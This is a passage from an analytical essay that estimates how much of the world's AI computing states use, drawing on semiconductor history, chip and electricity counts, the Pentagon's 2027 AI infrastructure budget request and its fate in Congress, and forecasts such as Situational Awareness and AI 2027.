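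Once the circuits were cheap, other buyers found uses for them. Between 1964 and 1968 the government's purchases a little more than tripled, while everyone else's grew more than thirtyfold. The government's share therefore fell, even though it never cut its purchases in this period.

This is compatible with the contest models, in which economic growth leaves the military fraction of all resources unchanged. Defence took about 9% of US output in both 1960 and 1968, according to the government's historical budget tables, but civilians used chips more heavily by 1968. If we treat all government purchases as military and ignore exports, semiconductors made up roughly nine times as large a share of military spending as of civilian spending in 1960, and a little over three times as large a share in 1968. At today's budgets, that ratio would have to be 39 for armed forces to have most AI computing.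 Semiconductors as a whole never came close to it, even at the height of the Cold War, though integrated circuits did for the few years when they had hardly any civilian buyers.

### What the state kept

The government's share of spending on computer research and development fell from about three quarters in 1950 to 15% in 1979. But most of what companies count as research and development is product development. If development is left out, the government still paid for about 40% of computer research in the early 1980s. The Pentagon provided about 60% of federal funding for computer science research between 1976 and 1995, according to the National Research Council.

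Much of this money went to work with no immediate military use. ARPA, the Pentagon agency for long-range research, opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider, who wanted computers to help people think. One of his successors, Robert Taylor, emphasised networks. The office had $15 million in 1965, yet ARPA affected computer science more in that decade than any other government agency. Military funding clearly gave the Pentagon influence, but the people running the office used it to pursue general-purpose computing.

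The Pentagon also helped set standards. In 1959 it brought together experts from government, universities and industry to define a common programming language for business. They produced COBOL, and two manufacturers had working versions by 1960. Military buyers probably also hastened the change from germanium to silicon, because they needed devices that worked over a wider range of temperatures. Silicon turned out to have other advantages for integrated circuits, so the industry might have adopted it without military demand.

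Government influence over the largest computers lasted longer. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, commissioned the first supercomputer, LARC, with a specification that forced bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. Half of the Stretch supercomputers that IBM sold went to nuclear weapons research. IBM and the NSA built a codebreaking computer, Harvest, which ran from 1962 to 1976. The weapons laboratories later bought computers whose design they had not funded, such as the Cray-1.

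Livermore still buys some of the fastest computers available. Its El Capitan, built mainly for nuclear weapons work, ranked as the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2024, although companies own most of the supercomputers built for AI. But machines like El Capitan add less to a state's AI capacity than their speed suggests. Daniels and Chang (2021) observe in *National Power After AI* that the US government's supercomputers tend to be specialised for other work and hard for outside agencies to use, so commercial clouds may serve it better for some kinds of AI.

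The Pentagon was much less able to keep its influence over ordinary chips. It wanted parts that could withstand heat and radiation and that manufacturers would keep making throughout a weapon's life. As its share of sales fell, fewer companies thought such parts worth making, and military electronics fell behind civilian electronics. In 1979 the Pentagon started a programme to catch up, which began at about $200 million and grew to nearly $1 billion by 1988. Intel refused from the start to take part. By 1988 only one military system, the F-111D jet, was receiving the new chips, and companies outside the programme were developing similar ones with their own money.

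### Total war

The largest rise in the military share of the US economy in modern history came during the Second World War. Defence spending rose from under 2% of output in 1940 to about 38% in 1944, then fell below 4% by 1948, according to the US government's budget tables. In some industries the military share rose well above the average. The government stopped civilian car production in February 1942, and the car factories made military equipment for most of the rest of the war.

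In the two-rival contest model with a decisiveness of 1, spending 38% of output on fighting corresponds to a contestable fraction of 76%, so the United States spent as if its enemies could take most of what it had. If defence took 38% of output again, armed forces would use most AI computing once each military dollar bought a little over 1.6 times as much of it as a civilian dollar. The gap for semiconductors in 1968 was larger.

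Data centres would also be easier to convert than car factories, because the same chips can run a civilian model one day and a military one the next. It is therefore quite possible that military work would take up most AI computing in a world war, perhaps within weeks of a government order. That majority might not last, since defence took more than a third of US output for only about three years during the Second World War.

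### Nuclear technology and aircraft

States have controlled some other technologies more tightly than computing, and for longer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the US government a monopoly on the material for nuclear weapons and on the plants that made it. Congress let companies own reactors in 1954, but they couldn't own the fuel until 1964. Aircraft companies stayed in private hands, but military orders supplied most of their income for much of the Cold War. The economist Richard Levin, whom Slomovic quotes, judged that public policy contributed only modestly to microelectronics compared with aviation.

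Part of the difference comes from how useful each technology was to civilians. A cheap chip is useful in almost any machine, whereas bombers are useful only to air forces and power reactors only to electricity companies. The law also mattered. Bell Labs feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor, so it told them about the invention only a week before announcing it to the public. If the armed forces had known earlier, rules more like those for uranium might have governed chips for their first decade.

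In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that every dual-use technology that has changed the balance of power between states has come under government authority. He thinks AI is following the same path, and expects a permanent split between commercial AI and a secret national security version. Chips are a serious counterexample if authority means owning the technology or buying most of it, since they guided nuclear missiles and still became an overwhelmingly civilian product. They fit his account better if it means the power to restrict how companies use and sell the technology. Even in the 1980s, when the military share of the market had fallen to about 7%, the Pentagon limited the commercial use of chips from its own programme.

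AI seems closer to chips than to uranium, because it has so many civilian uses. But a government that came to see the most capable models as weapons in themselves could still treat them like uranium, and we couldn't predict from the history of chips whether that would happen.

That history is also a poor guide to how the military share of AI computing will change. The state was at first almost the only customer for integrated circuits, so its share could only fall, whereas civilian buyers already dominate AI computing. A military majority would require a large rise from a low base, and only a world war has turned a large civilian industry into a mainly military one. The defence build-up around 1980 brought a much smaller rise, with the government's share of computer research and development going from 15% in 1979 to about 20% in 1983.

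## Counting chips and budgets

States probably use between 1% and 6% of the world's AI compute today, and 2% is a reasonable single guess. Governments don't publish the figure, so any estimate has to combine a fairly good count of the world's chips with much weaker evidence about what states do with them. The count alone is enough to show that states don't use most AI compute.

### The world total

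The 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 include some that were not yet running. If installation takes three months, as the cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025, about 16 million were running; Epoch AI puts the number at about 12 million if it takes six. Later that year, CoreWeave cut its installation time to a few weeks, but chipmakers may book a sale before the buyer receives the chips, which adds to the delay, so 16 million is a sensible middle figure.

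The total tripled during 2025. Epoch AI expects spending to grow by about 70% in 2026. Because chips are also improving, that suggests two to three times as much computing capacity. At that rate, chipmakers will have sold 40 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Outsiders can't inspect most data centres, so they estimate what a developer uses from its electricity and its bills. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025. An H100, with its share of the server and other equipment, draws about 1,453 watts, so one megawatt can run 688 of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but is 2.53 times as fast, which gives about 1,210 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, which averages about 945 per megawatt:

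1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's full model also allows for older chips and for uncertainty about what the 1,900 megawatts cover. Its central estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 gives a similar figure, 1.64 million.

The figures for other developers are less reliable. The figure for Anthropic's capacity, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. This gives about 1.1 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, depending on how many of Anthropic's chips are Amazon's. Elon Musk's xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch AI adds roughly 15% of the world total for Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory, and concludes that these five developers probably used less than half of all AI compute.

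The rest ran recommender systems, smaller companies' models and whatever cloud customers wanted. State use is hardest to see in this part of the total, which is large enough that a lot of state use could go unnoticed.

Electricity and money limit how much computing states could conceal. To use most of the 16 million H100-equivalents, they would need more than 8 million. That many would draw about 8.5 gigawatts, over four times OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. At that price, renting 8 million for a year would cost about $140 billion. The entire US intelligence budget, including satellites and salaries, was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the government's published totals. Several governments together could afford such a fleet, but to hide it they would have to take half the output of a few chipmakers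 without investors, cloud companies or electricity suppliers noticing.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon, which the present administration calls the Department of War, wants far more AI compute than it has. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. It asked for more, $53.6 billion, for drones and defences against them.

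According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Pentagon has been buying disconnected clusters of GPUs as needs arose, an approach it considers inefficient and too expensive to continue. It now wants government-owned data centres, along with some that contractors own and run. It also wants to put regional centres beside its military commands, in the United States and abroad, and pack smaller sets of chips into containers that troops can move.

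Early reports gave very different figures for this programme because the money sits in three accounts. The budget tables show how they add up:

| Account | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Equipment bought by the Secretary's office, the "AI Arsenal" | 29.5 |
| Equipment bought by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | 4.2 |
| DISA operations and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Total | 46.0 |

MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported the $4.2 billion from the first budget documents, before the Pentagon released the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* covered the $29.5 billion a few weeks later. Both figures are correct, but they are parts of the $46.0 billion, so adding them to it would count the same money twice.

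The AI Arsenal would pay for heavily protected data centres at several sites, approved for the most sensitive intelligence, and for their first chips. It would greatly enlarge the equipment account of the Secretary's office. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) shows that the office had $2.1 billion for equipment of every kind in fiscal 2026 and requested $30.7 billion for 2027. The regular budget has nothing for the AI Arsenal in 2027, and less than $0.5 billion a year planned for the whole account through 2031. So the Pentagon was asking for a single large payment, with no regular money in that account to replace the chips when they age.

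DISA's $4.2 billion was also new. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request…* reports that the programme received nothing in 2025 or 2026. The $12.3 billion for operations is harder to interpret. The Pentagon normally spends such money on services, leases, staff and electricity, so a good part of it might go to renting computing instead of buying it.

Some of the new capacity would serve civilians. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI across the whole federal government. That civilian use wouldn't count towards the state share, even though the Pentagon had paid for the chips.

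The request also included $2.4 billion for a classified programme called "AI-Enabled Deterrence" and $0.5 billion for projects such as AI-written intelligence reports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, counts $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. That total is a poor guide to the amount of computing because much of the additional money would buy software and communications.

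### What Congress did with the request

All $46.0 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget bill that is separate from yearly appropriations and can pass the Senate by a simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) pointed out in July that leading Republican appropriators already doubted the bill would happen. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from more reliable funding, but later events supported the warning.

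House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defence in July, about a sixth of what the White House wanted, as Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*. The House adopted the budget resolution containing the proposal by two votes. The Senate didn't vote on one before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of the Congress that begins in January 2027.

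President Trump then urged Republicans to pass the full $350 billion while they still had a majority. According to *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026), observers considered this a long shot, and some Pentagon officials were reportedly already working with congressional committees on a smaller budget. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called it an open question whether they had the votes, CBS News reported in *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought any bill that did pass would have to be smaller and make up for the cost of operations in Venezuela and Iran.

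Congress could also fund AI infrastructure through the regular budget. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted a defence bill of nearly $1.1 trillion, which included almost $69 billion that the administration had requested through reconciliation. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for long-term munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter. If all of this comes out of the $69 billion, about $13 billion is left for the administration's other reconciliation requests, including another $3 billion for drones. In that case, the bill could fund at most 29% of the AI infrastructure request, and it may fund none.

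The Senate Appropriations Committee objects to one-time money on principle. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that steady yearly funding gives companies a better reason to expand production. It also complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. The case for yearly funding is strongest for munitions, which the Pentagon buys every year. It applies less clearly to a data centre, which is mostly a single large purchase, though its chips need replacing after several years.

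Picon (2026) reports in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* that the House committee's defence bill gained a requirement in June to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases. So some legislators had doubts about where the data centres would go as well as how to pay for them.

The Congressional Research Service noted in the summer that Congress had passed neither the yearly law that authorises defence programmes nor the one that pays for them. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the Senate's spending bill was still a committee draft on 15 November. When the committee published the bill on 19 November, Congress had not enacted a reconciliation bill or a regular defence budget for 2027, and the Pentagon had received none of the $46.0 billion.

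### How much $46 billion would buy

Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. If the Pentagon received the full amount and spent all of it within one year, its programme would equal 4.6% of that total. Every more realistic assumption gives a smaller figure:

| Assumption | Spending in one year ($ billion) | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon spends the full request in a year | 46.0 | 4.6% |
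| It spends only the equipment money in a year | 33.7 | 3.4% |
| It spends half the request in the first year | 23.0 | 2.3% |
| Senate bill funds AI infrastructure with all its spare $13 billion | 13.0 | 1.3% |
| Pentagon spreads the full request over four years | 11.5 | 1.2% |
| Congress provides nothing | 0 | 0% |

Greenberg Traurig describes the $46 billion as a multi-year investment, so the lower rows of the table deserve more weight than the top one. World spending is also likely to grow while the Pentagon is building, which would reduce every percentage in the table.

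We can also convert the request into chips. If capital spending grew by 70% to reach $1 trillion in 2026, it was about $590 billion in 2025. The world's stock grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, at a cost of roughly $44,000 each, including the buildings. At the same price, $46 billion would buy about a million. That would have been 5% of all the AI compute ever sold by the end of 2025, but it would be only 1.7% to 2.6% of the 40 to 60 million expected a year later. (Secure buildings cost more than ordinary ones, and newer chips give more speed for the money, so the true number could be somewhat lower or higher.)

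Even the full request would therefore leave the Pentagon with less computing than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But Paul Scharre estimates that the department's total AI spending was under $10 billion, so the request would still be a huge change.

### Classified clouds and intelligence agencies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also rent computing from commercial companies, which run separate data centres for secret work. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. The contract comes to about $1.6 billion a year if the Pentagon spends the full amount, and it covers storage, databases and ordinary software as well as AI. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) signed a separate agreement with five companies in 2020, and press reports valued it at tens of billions of dollars over 15 years.

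In November 2025 Amazon announced a much larger plan to invest up to $50 billion in AI and high-performance computing for US government customers, with construction to start in 2026. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts to its top-secret, secret and less restricted government cloud regions. At 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, that is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and newer chips would raise the figure.

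This plan is bigger than the Pentagon's own request, and it doesn't need a reconciliation bill. Amazon would own the chips and recover the cost by renting them out, so the Pentagon's spending would appear as service payments spread over many offices, and anyone who looked only at equipment budgets would miss it. But $50 billion is an upper limit, civilian agencies will use some of the capacity, and Amazon will presumably build more slowly if government customers don't appear.

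The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budget but keeps the breakdown secret. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided $76.5 billion for national intelligence programmes and $29.8 billion for military ones, which are part of the Pentagon's budget. The NSA has historically had the greatest demand for computers of any intelligence agency. In the 2013 budget that Edward Snowden leaked, it had about a fifth of the money for national programmes. If it still has the same share, its budget is about $16 billion.

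An agency that collects enormous amounts of text, speech and imagery has obvious uses for AI, so it may well spend a larger fraction of its budget on computing than an army does. But $2.3 billion a year on AI compute would be 15% of the NSA's estimated budget, or 3% of all national intelligence spending. Spending much more seems hard to do without cutting satellites, staff and data collection.

### What AI companies earn from defence

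If armed forces used a large share of the leading AI developers' compute, they would probably also provide a large share of those developers' revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, so its contract could have supplied at most 4.4% of that, even if the Pentagon had paid it all that year. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion, and $200 million would be 0.4% of that.

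OpenAI's revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, so the full contract would have been about 1.5% of that. These contracts leave out some spending, because an office can also buy the same models through a cloud company or a defence contractor. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's sales through cloud companies were roughly $1 billion in 2025. Even if a tenth of that came from military and intelligence customers, which would be surprisingly high, it would add only about two percentage points to the defence share of Anthropic's revenue.

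Revenue is an imperfect guide to compute. A developer might sell to the government at a loss to win influence or later contracts, and revenue would then understate how much computing the military uses. Secure systems can also be expensive to set up and lightly used, in which case revenue would overstate it.

Some companies do depend on the state. Palantir, which sells data analysis and targeting software, earned about 55% of its $2.87 billion revenue in 2024 from government customers, though these include civilian agencies such as health services. But Palantir mostly runs its software on other companies' clouds, and its 2024 revenue was smaller than Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Smaller defence technology firms have even less effect on total AI computing. Lackey cites a finding that the defence technology sector receives less than 1% of the Pentagon's contract money.

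### Public supercomputers

Data on who owns the machines provide another check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 large AI systems that began operating in 2019 or later. Companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, leaving less than a fifth for governments and universities.

The state share is probably below 20%. Public machines mostly do science, and those run by weapons laboratories, such as El Capitan, spend much of their time on physical simulations instead of AI. The data also cover only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power. Companies often hide their systems, while universities and public laboratories like to announce theirs, so the public share is probably much lower among the missing systems.

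If the data include every public machine, and these hold 20% of the computing power recorded, then public machines have 2% to 4% of the world total, because the data cover only 10% to 20% of it. Classified systems would raise this figure, and leaving out civilian science would lower it, probably by more than half. The state share from government-owned machines would then be about 1% or 2% at most, not counting computing that states rent.

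### China, Europe and Israel

China's published defence budget has no line for AI computing. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, close to what the US military was spending then. The estimate covers drones, software and sensors as well as computing. It also predates the boom in language models, so AI spending is probably much higher now.

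In Pilz and colleagues' data, China had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputing power and the United States about 75%. If the Chinese state used a tenth of the country's capacity for military, intelligence and political purposes, that would add 1.5 percentage points to the share of the world's capacity that states use this way. Nobody outside the Chinese government seems able to say whether a tenth is too high or too low. Chinese companies own many of the relevant chips, and police and censors can require those companies' services without buying chips themselves.

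European governments have published plans for military AI, but the sums are small compared with US spending. France planned to spend about €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030, and in 2024 it ordered a classified AI supercomputer from HP and Orange. Europe's fastest civilian supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. If the German army took over the whole machine, states' share of the world's AI computing would rise by 0.15 percentage points.

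Israel's armed forces use commercial clouds heavily. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that their use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose to nearly 200 times its earlier level within months of the October 2023 attack. An army can thus increase its use of rented AI very quickly in wartime, but we can't convert this increase into a number of chips without knowing the starting level. The Israeli government's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, called Nimbus, covers civilian ministries too. Israel's total military spending was about $46.5 billion in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. If Israel spent 1% of that on AI computing, it could rent less than 0.2% of the world's running AI compute.

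### An estimate of today's share

At $2 an hour, renting all 16 million running H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $280 billion. So for every $2.8 billion a year that states spend on AI computing, their share rises by one percentage point. The estimates below use this price, and every spending range is a judgement:

| User | Yearly spending on AI compute ($ billion) | Share of world AI compute |
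|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 1.0–4.0 | 0.4–1.4% |
| US intelligence agencies | 0.4–2.3 | 0.1–0.8% |
| Other countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies | 0.4–6.3 | 0.1–2.3% |
| Surveillance, censorship, propaganda and campaigning | 0.3–4.0 | 0.1–1.4% |
| Total | 2.1–16.6 | 0.8–5.9% |

The Pentagon range is based on computing taking between a tenth and two fifths of a $10 billion AI budget, with the rest going to software, staff and equipment. The range for US intelligence agencies is based on AI computing taking between 0.5% and 3% of the national programmes' money. The range for all other countries together runs from about a quarter of the US amount to the same amount. The upper end is possible because their combined military budgets are about 1.7 times America's, but most have bought much less AI. The range for political uses is the least certain, since so much of it depends on China.

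The guess of 2% is nearly three times the low total and about a third of the high one. The high total is correct only if every row is at its upper limit, which is unlikely unless something that affects them all, such as secrecy, has led outside observers to underestimate each one.

Secrecy is the most obvious source of error, and it mostly hides state use. But a secret programme still needs chips, electricity and money, and its chips appear in the sales figures even when their user is unknown. A secret programme would need 1.6 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as OpenAI had, to raise the state share by 10 percentage points. One a tenth of that size could easily exist, but it would add only one point.

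The estimate for rented capacity is more likely to be far off, partly because it depends on the price states pay. Epoch AI's 90% range for what Anthropic paid in 2024 is about $1.50 to $2.50 an hour. If the true average was $1.50, the high total in the table would be about 8% instead of 6%. But states probably pay more than Anthropic for secure computing, so they get fewer chips for the same money.

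Even with better data, dual-use chips would still cause error in the estimate. It leaves out nearly all the computing used for social media feeds, and counting Meta's recommender systems as political would more than triple the best guess.

The chips inside weapons add little to the world's AI compute. An Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots, has about 7% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. A million drones carrying one each would together match about 70,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the world's running AI compute, and most military drones carry something much weaker.

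The estimated share could rise by two or three percentage points if Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts came into use soon and served mainly military and intelligence customers. Approval of the Pentagon's full request would have a similar effect, but adding the two would count some users twice. Reliable figures on how much computing China's security agencies use could move the estimate by a point or more in either direction. If AI developers and cloud companies published how much of their computing serves defence and intelligence customers, that would narrow the estimate's range more than any government budget could, because the companies know how many chips those customers use.

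## Projections of the state share

States probably use about 2% of the world's AI compute. They would have to raise their spending quickly just to keep that share, because companies' spending on AI is growing much faster than military budgets. Their share could still reach half within ten years, but probably only if the US government took over companies' existing data centres, or if commercial investment stopped growing while armed forces spent a third of their budgets on AI computing.

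### How fast state spending would have to grow

If Congress had paid for the Pentagon's whole 2027 request and the Pentagon had spent it in one year, it would have made up 4.6% of the world's yearly AI spending. Everyone else would have spent about 21 times as much. If state spending grows by a factor g each year relative to all other spending, the two become equal after:

years = ln(95.4 ÷ 4.6) ÷ ln(g)

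The state share would reach half in about 4.4 years if state spending doubled every year relative to all other spending, and in about 11.5 years if it grew 30% a year on the same measure. These estimates include the spending request, which Congress hasn't approved, so 2% is a more realistic starting share. From there, reaching half would take 5.6 years at the faster rate or almost 15 at the slower one.

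Half of a year's spending is less than half of the chips, because companies would still have what they bought earlier. Suppose companies spend $954 billion every year, while states start at $46 billion and double. States then outspend companies for the first time in the sixth year, but their total purchases don't overtake until the eighth. (Newer chips are faster, which shortens the delay.)

States would find it very hard to double their spending relative to companies' spending every year, because companies are spending more each year too. If companies' spending grows by 70% a year, the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, states would have to spend 3.4 times as much each year as the year before. Their spending would rise from $46 billion to $156 billion, then $532 billion, then $1.8 trillion.

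### What military budgets could pay for

World military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Half of $1 trillion in yearly AI spending would equal 17% of that total, or 52% of the $954 billion that the United States spent on its military.

This comparison understates what states would have to spend for the majority claim to hold, because it fixes total AI spending at $1 trillion. Under that limit, companies would have to cut their own spending almost in half. If they kept spending $954 billion, states would have to match it. That is also what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025, a third of world military spending.

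The table shows how much states would have to spend to reach a half share if companies' spending keeps growing. The percentages are relative to the world's military spending in 2025.

| Yearly growth in companies' AI spending | State spending needed after 4.4 years | State spending needed after 11.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.95 trillion (33%) | $0.95 trillion (33%) |
| 10% | $1.4 trillion (50%) | $2.9 trillion (99%) |
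| 30% | $3.0 trillion (104%) | $20 trillion (685%) |
| 70% | $9.7 trillion (337%) | More than world output |

Growth of 70% a year can't last, since AI spending would exceed today's world output in about nine years. Epoch AI notes that AI investment already takes most of the operating profits of the leading cloud companies, and sees no guarantee of rapid growth after 2026. If the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI compute, worldwide investment would have to more than double each year for them to keep quadrupling their computing annually. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Military budgets would probably grow in such an economy too, so the bottom rows may be somewhat easier to reach than they look.

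Military spending has recently grown far more slowly. It rose by 2.9% worldwide in 2025 after inflation, and by only 14% in Europe, the fastest rise that SIPRI highlights. If armed forces kept putting the same fraction of their budgets into AI computing, and those budgets grew by 2.9% a year while companies' AI spending grew by 70%, the military share of AI spending would fall by almost two thirds in two years. To keep their share constant, armed forces would have to raise that fraction by about 65% every year.

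### Is there a spending race?

Paul Scharre doubts that armed forces are in a spending race. The summary of his interview with Rodriguez calls the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition", partly because AI accounts for about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre argues that armed forces usually gain most from working out how to use a new technology, as they had to with tanks and aircraft, rather than from having it first or having the best version.

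If Scharre is right, another $100 billion of chips would do little for an army that hasn't changed how it makes decisions. He expects warfare with large, cooperating drone swarms to take several decades to develop. Armed forces tend to be cautious about such changes, partly because they can't be sure what works until they fight a war.

The Pentagon later requested $46 billion for infrastructure alone, equal to 4.8% of US military spending in 2025, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to what the department wants. But Scharre's main point is about the ability to use AI, and a large budget request doesn't refute that.

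Scharre also describes how competition could increase military use of AI. If one side's machines make decisions faster, its rival may feel forced to automate too, even if that makes its decisions worse. Some of that computing would run on small chips inside drones and missiles, which don't count as AI compute here. Cyber operations, where adoption is expected to be fastest, according to the summary, would make more use of data centres.

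### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on a sudden political change rather than steady growth in military budgets. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares this change to the start of the Covid pandemic, when Congress went from near indifference to appropriating more than 10% of US output within weeks. He expects a similar reaction once officials see something frightening, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons, or discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the leading laboratories.

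The sums in Aschenbrenner's forecast are large enough to give the state a majority of AI spending. A tenth of US output is now more than $3 trillion. If the state spent that much on AI over three years and companies continued at their present level, it would account for slightly more than half of the total.

The comparison with Covid is weaker on timing, because a government can send money to households within weeks, while chip factories and power stations take years to build. At first, most of the extra money would raise prices or take chips away from other buyers.

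Aschenbrenner also argues that startups can't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no company boss should command what may be the most powerful weapon ever built. Both are good reasons for government control, but neither requires the government to use most of the chips. It could guard the data centres, vet the staff and approve each major decision while the companies kept serving civilian customers.

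*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight predictions from Aschenbrenner's essay two years after it appeared: three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Private investment had exceeded his projections. His prediction of a government project was still open, because national-security involvement was growing but no project existed. The fast growth in investment supports his view of how important AI would become, but it also raises the amount a government would have to spend to catch up.

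The one prediction the scorecard grades as wrong is that freely downloadable models would fade. In mid-2026 the best of them were about three to six months behind the leading closed models. The scorecard argues that this weakens the case for a government project, because rivals can soon get similar capabilities. That seems right if a few months' lead is worth little, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war.

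Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, found that Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was on AI revenue. Aschenbrenner had expected a yearly rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, but the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. Readers disputed whether a US–China arms race had begun. One saw no sign of it, and another thought Chinese investment was tiny by American standards and that Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. Harris's evaluation and the scorecard both relied heavily on research by Anthropic's model Claude, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate human evaluations.

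### The shares of compute in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a forecast of the state share. It tells the story of a race between two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

In the *AI 2027* scenario, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. Almost half of the country's AI compute goes to a group of companies led by DeepCent, and by August 2027 the share is about three quarters. According to the scenario's notes, the government doesn't take everything at first because recommendation algorithms and other services need chips, many clusters are small and scattered, and companies have already ordered some of the new chips for other purposes. China has a tenth of the world's AI compute in August 2027, so the DeepCent group has about 7.5% of the world total.

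The US government moves more slowly in *AI 2027*. Officials discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027, after seeing how well its model can hack. The President holds off because advisers from the technology industry warn that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". By August, the White House has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

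If the government carried out the plan, OpenBrain and DeepCent would together control 57.5% of AI compute, and both would be working closely with their governments. It isn't clear that this would count as a state majority. OpenBrain uses a quarter of its compute for experiments and 6% to run copies of its model as programmers, and it sells a cheaper model to the public. If we count only the compute used for military tasks, plus a proportional share of training, most of this computing is civilian. But if a government seized the chips to win an arms race, there would be a good case for counting the research as military too.

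Kokotajlo told Lawfare that at each point in AI 2027, the authors wrote what they thought was most likely to happen next. A story built this way can be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is about 11%. The dates were also less firm than the title suggests. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI that matches people at most mental work, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035.

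The record of AI 2027's capability forecasts has changed a good deal within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Then METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) uses this estimate to calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The calculation rests mainly on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

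### The politics so far

In June 2026 President Trump said the US government might take equity stakes in leading AI developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further than this plan, and Anthropic stayed out of it.

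Government stakes in AI companies, which Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) treats as nationalisation, would hardly change the state's share of AI computing. A fund that owned a tenth of OpenAI would have a claim on a tenth of its profits, but the company would still use its chips to answer customers' questions. The stake might give the government more influence over the company, depending on its voting rights.

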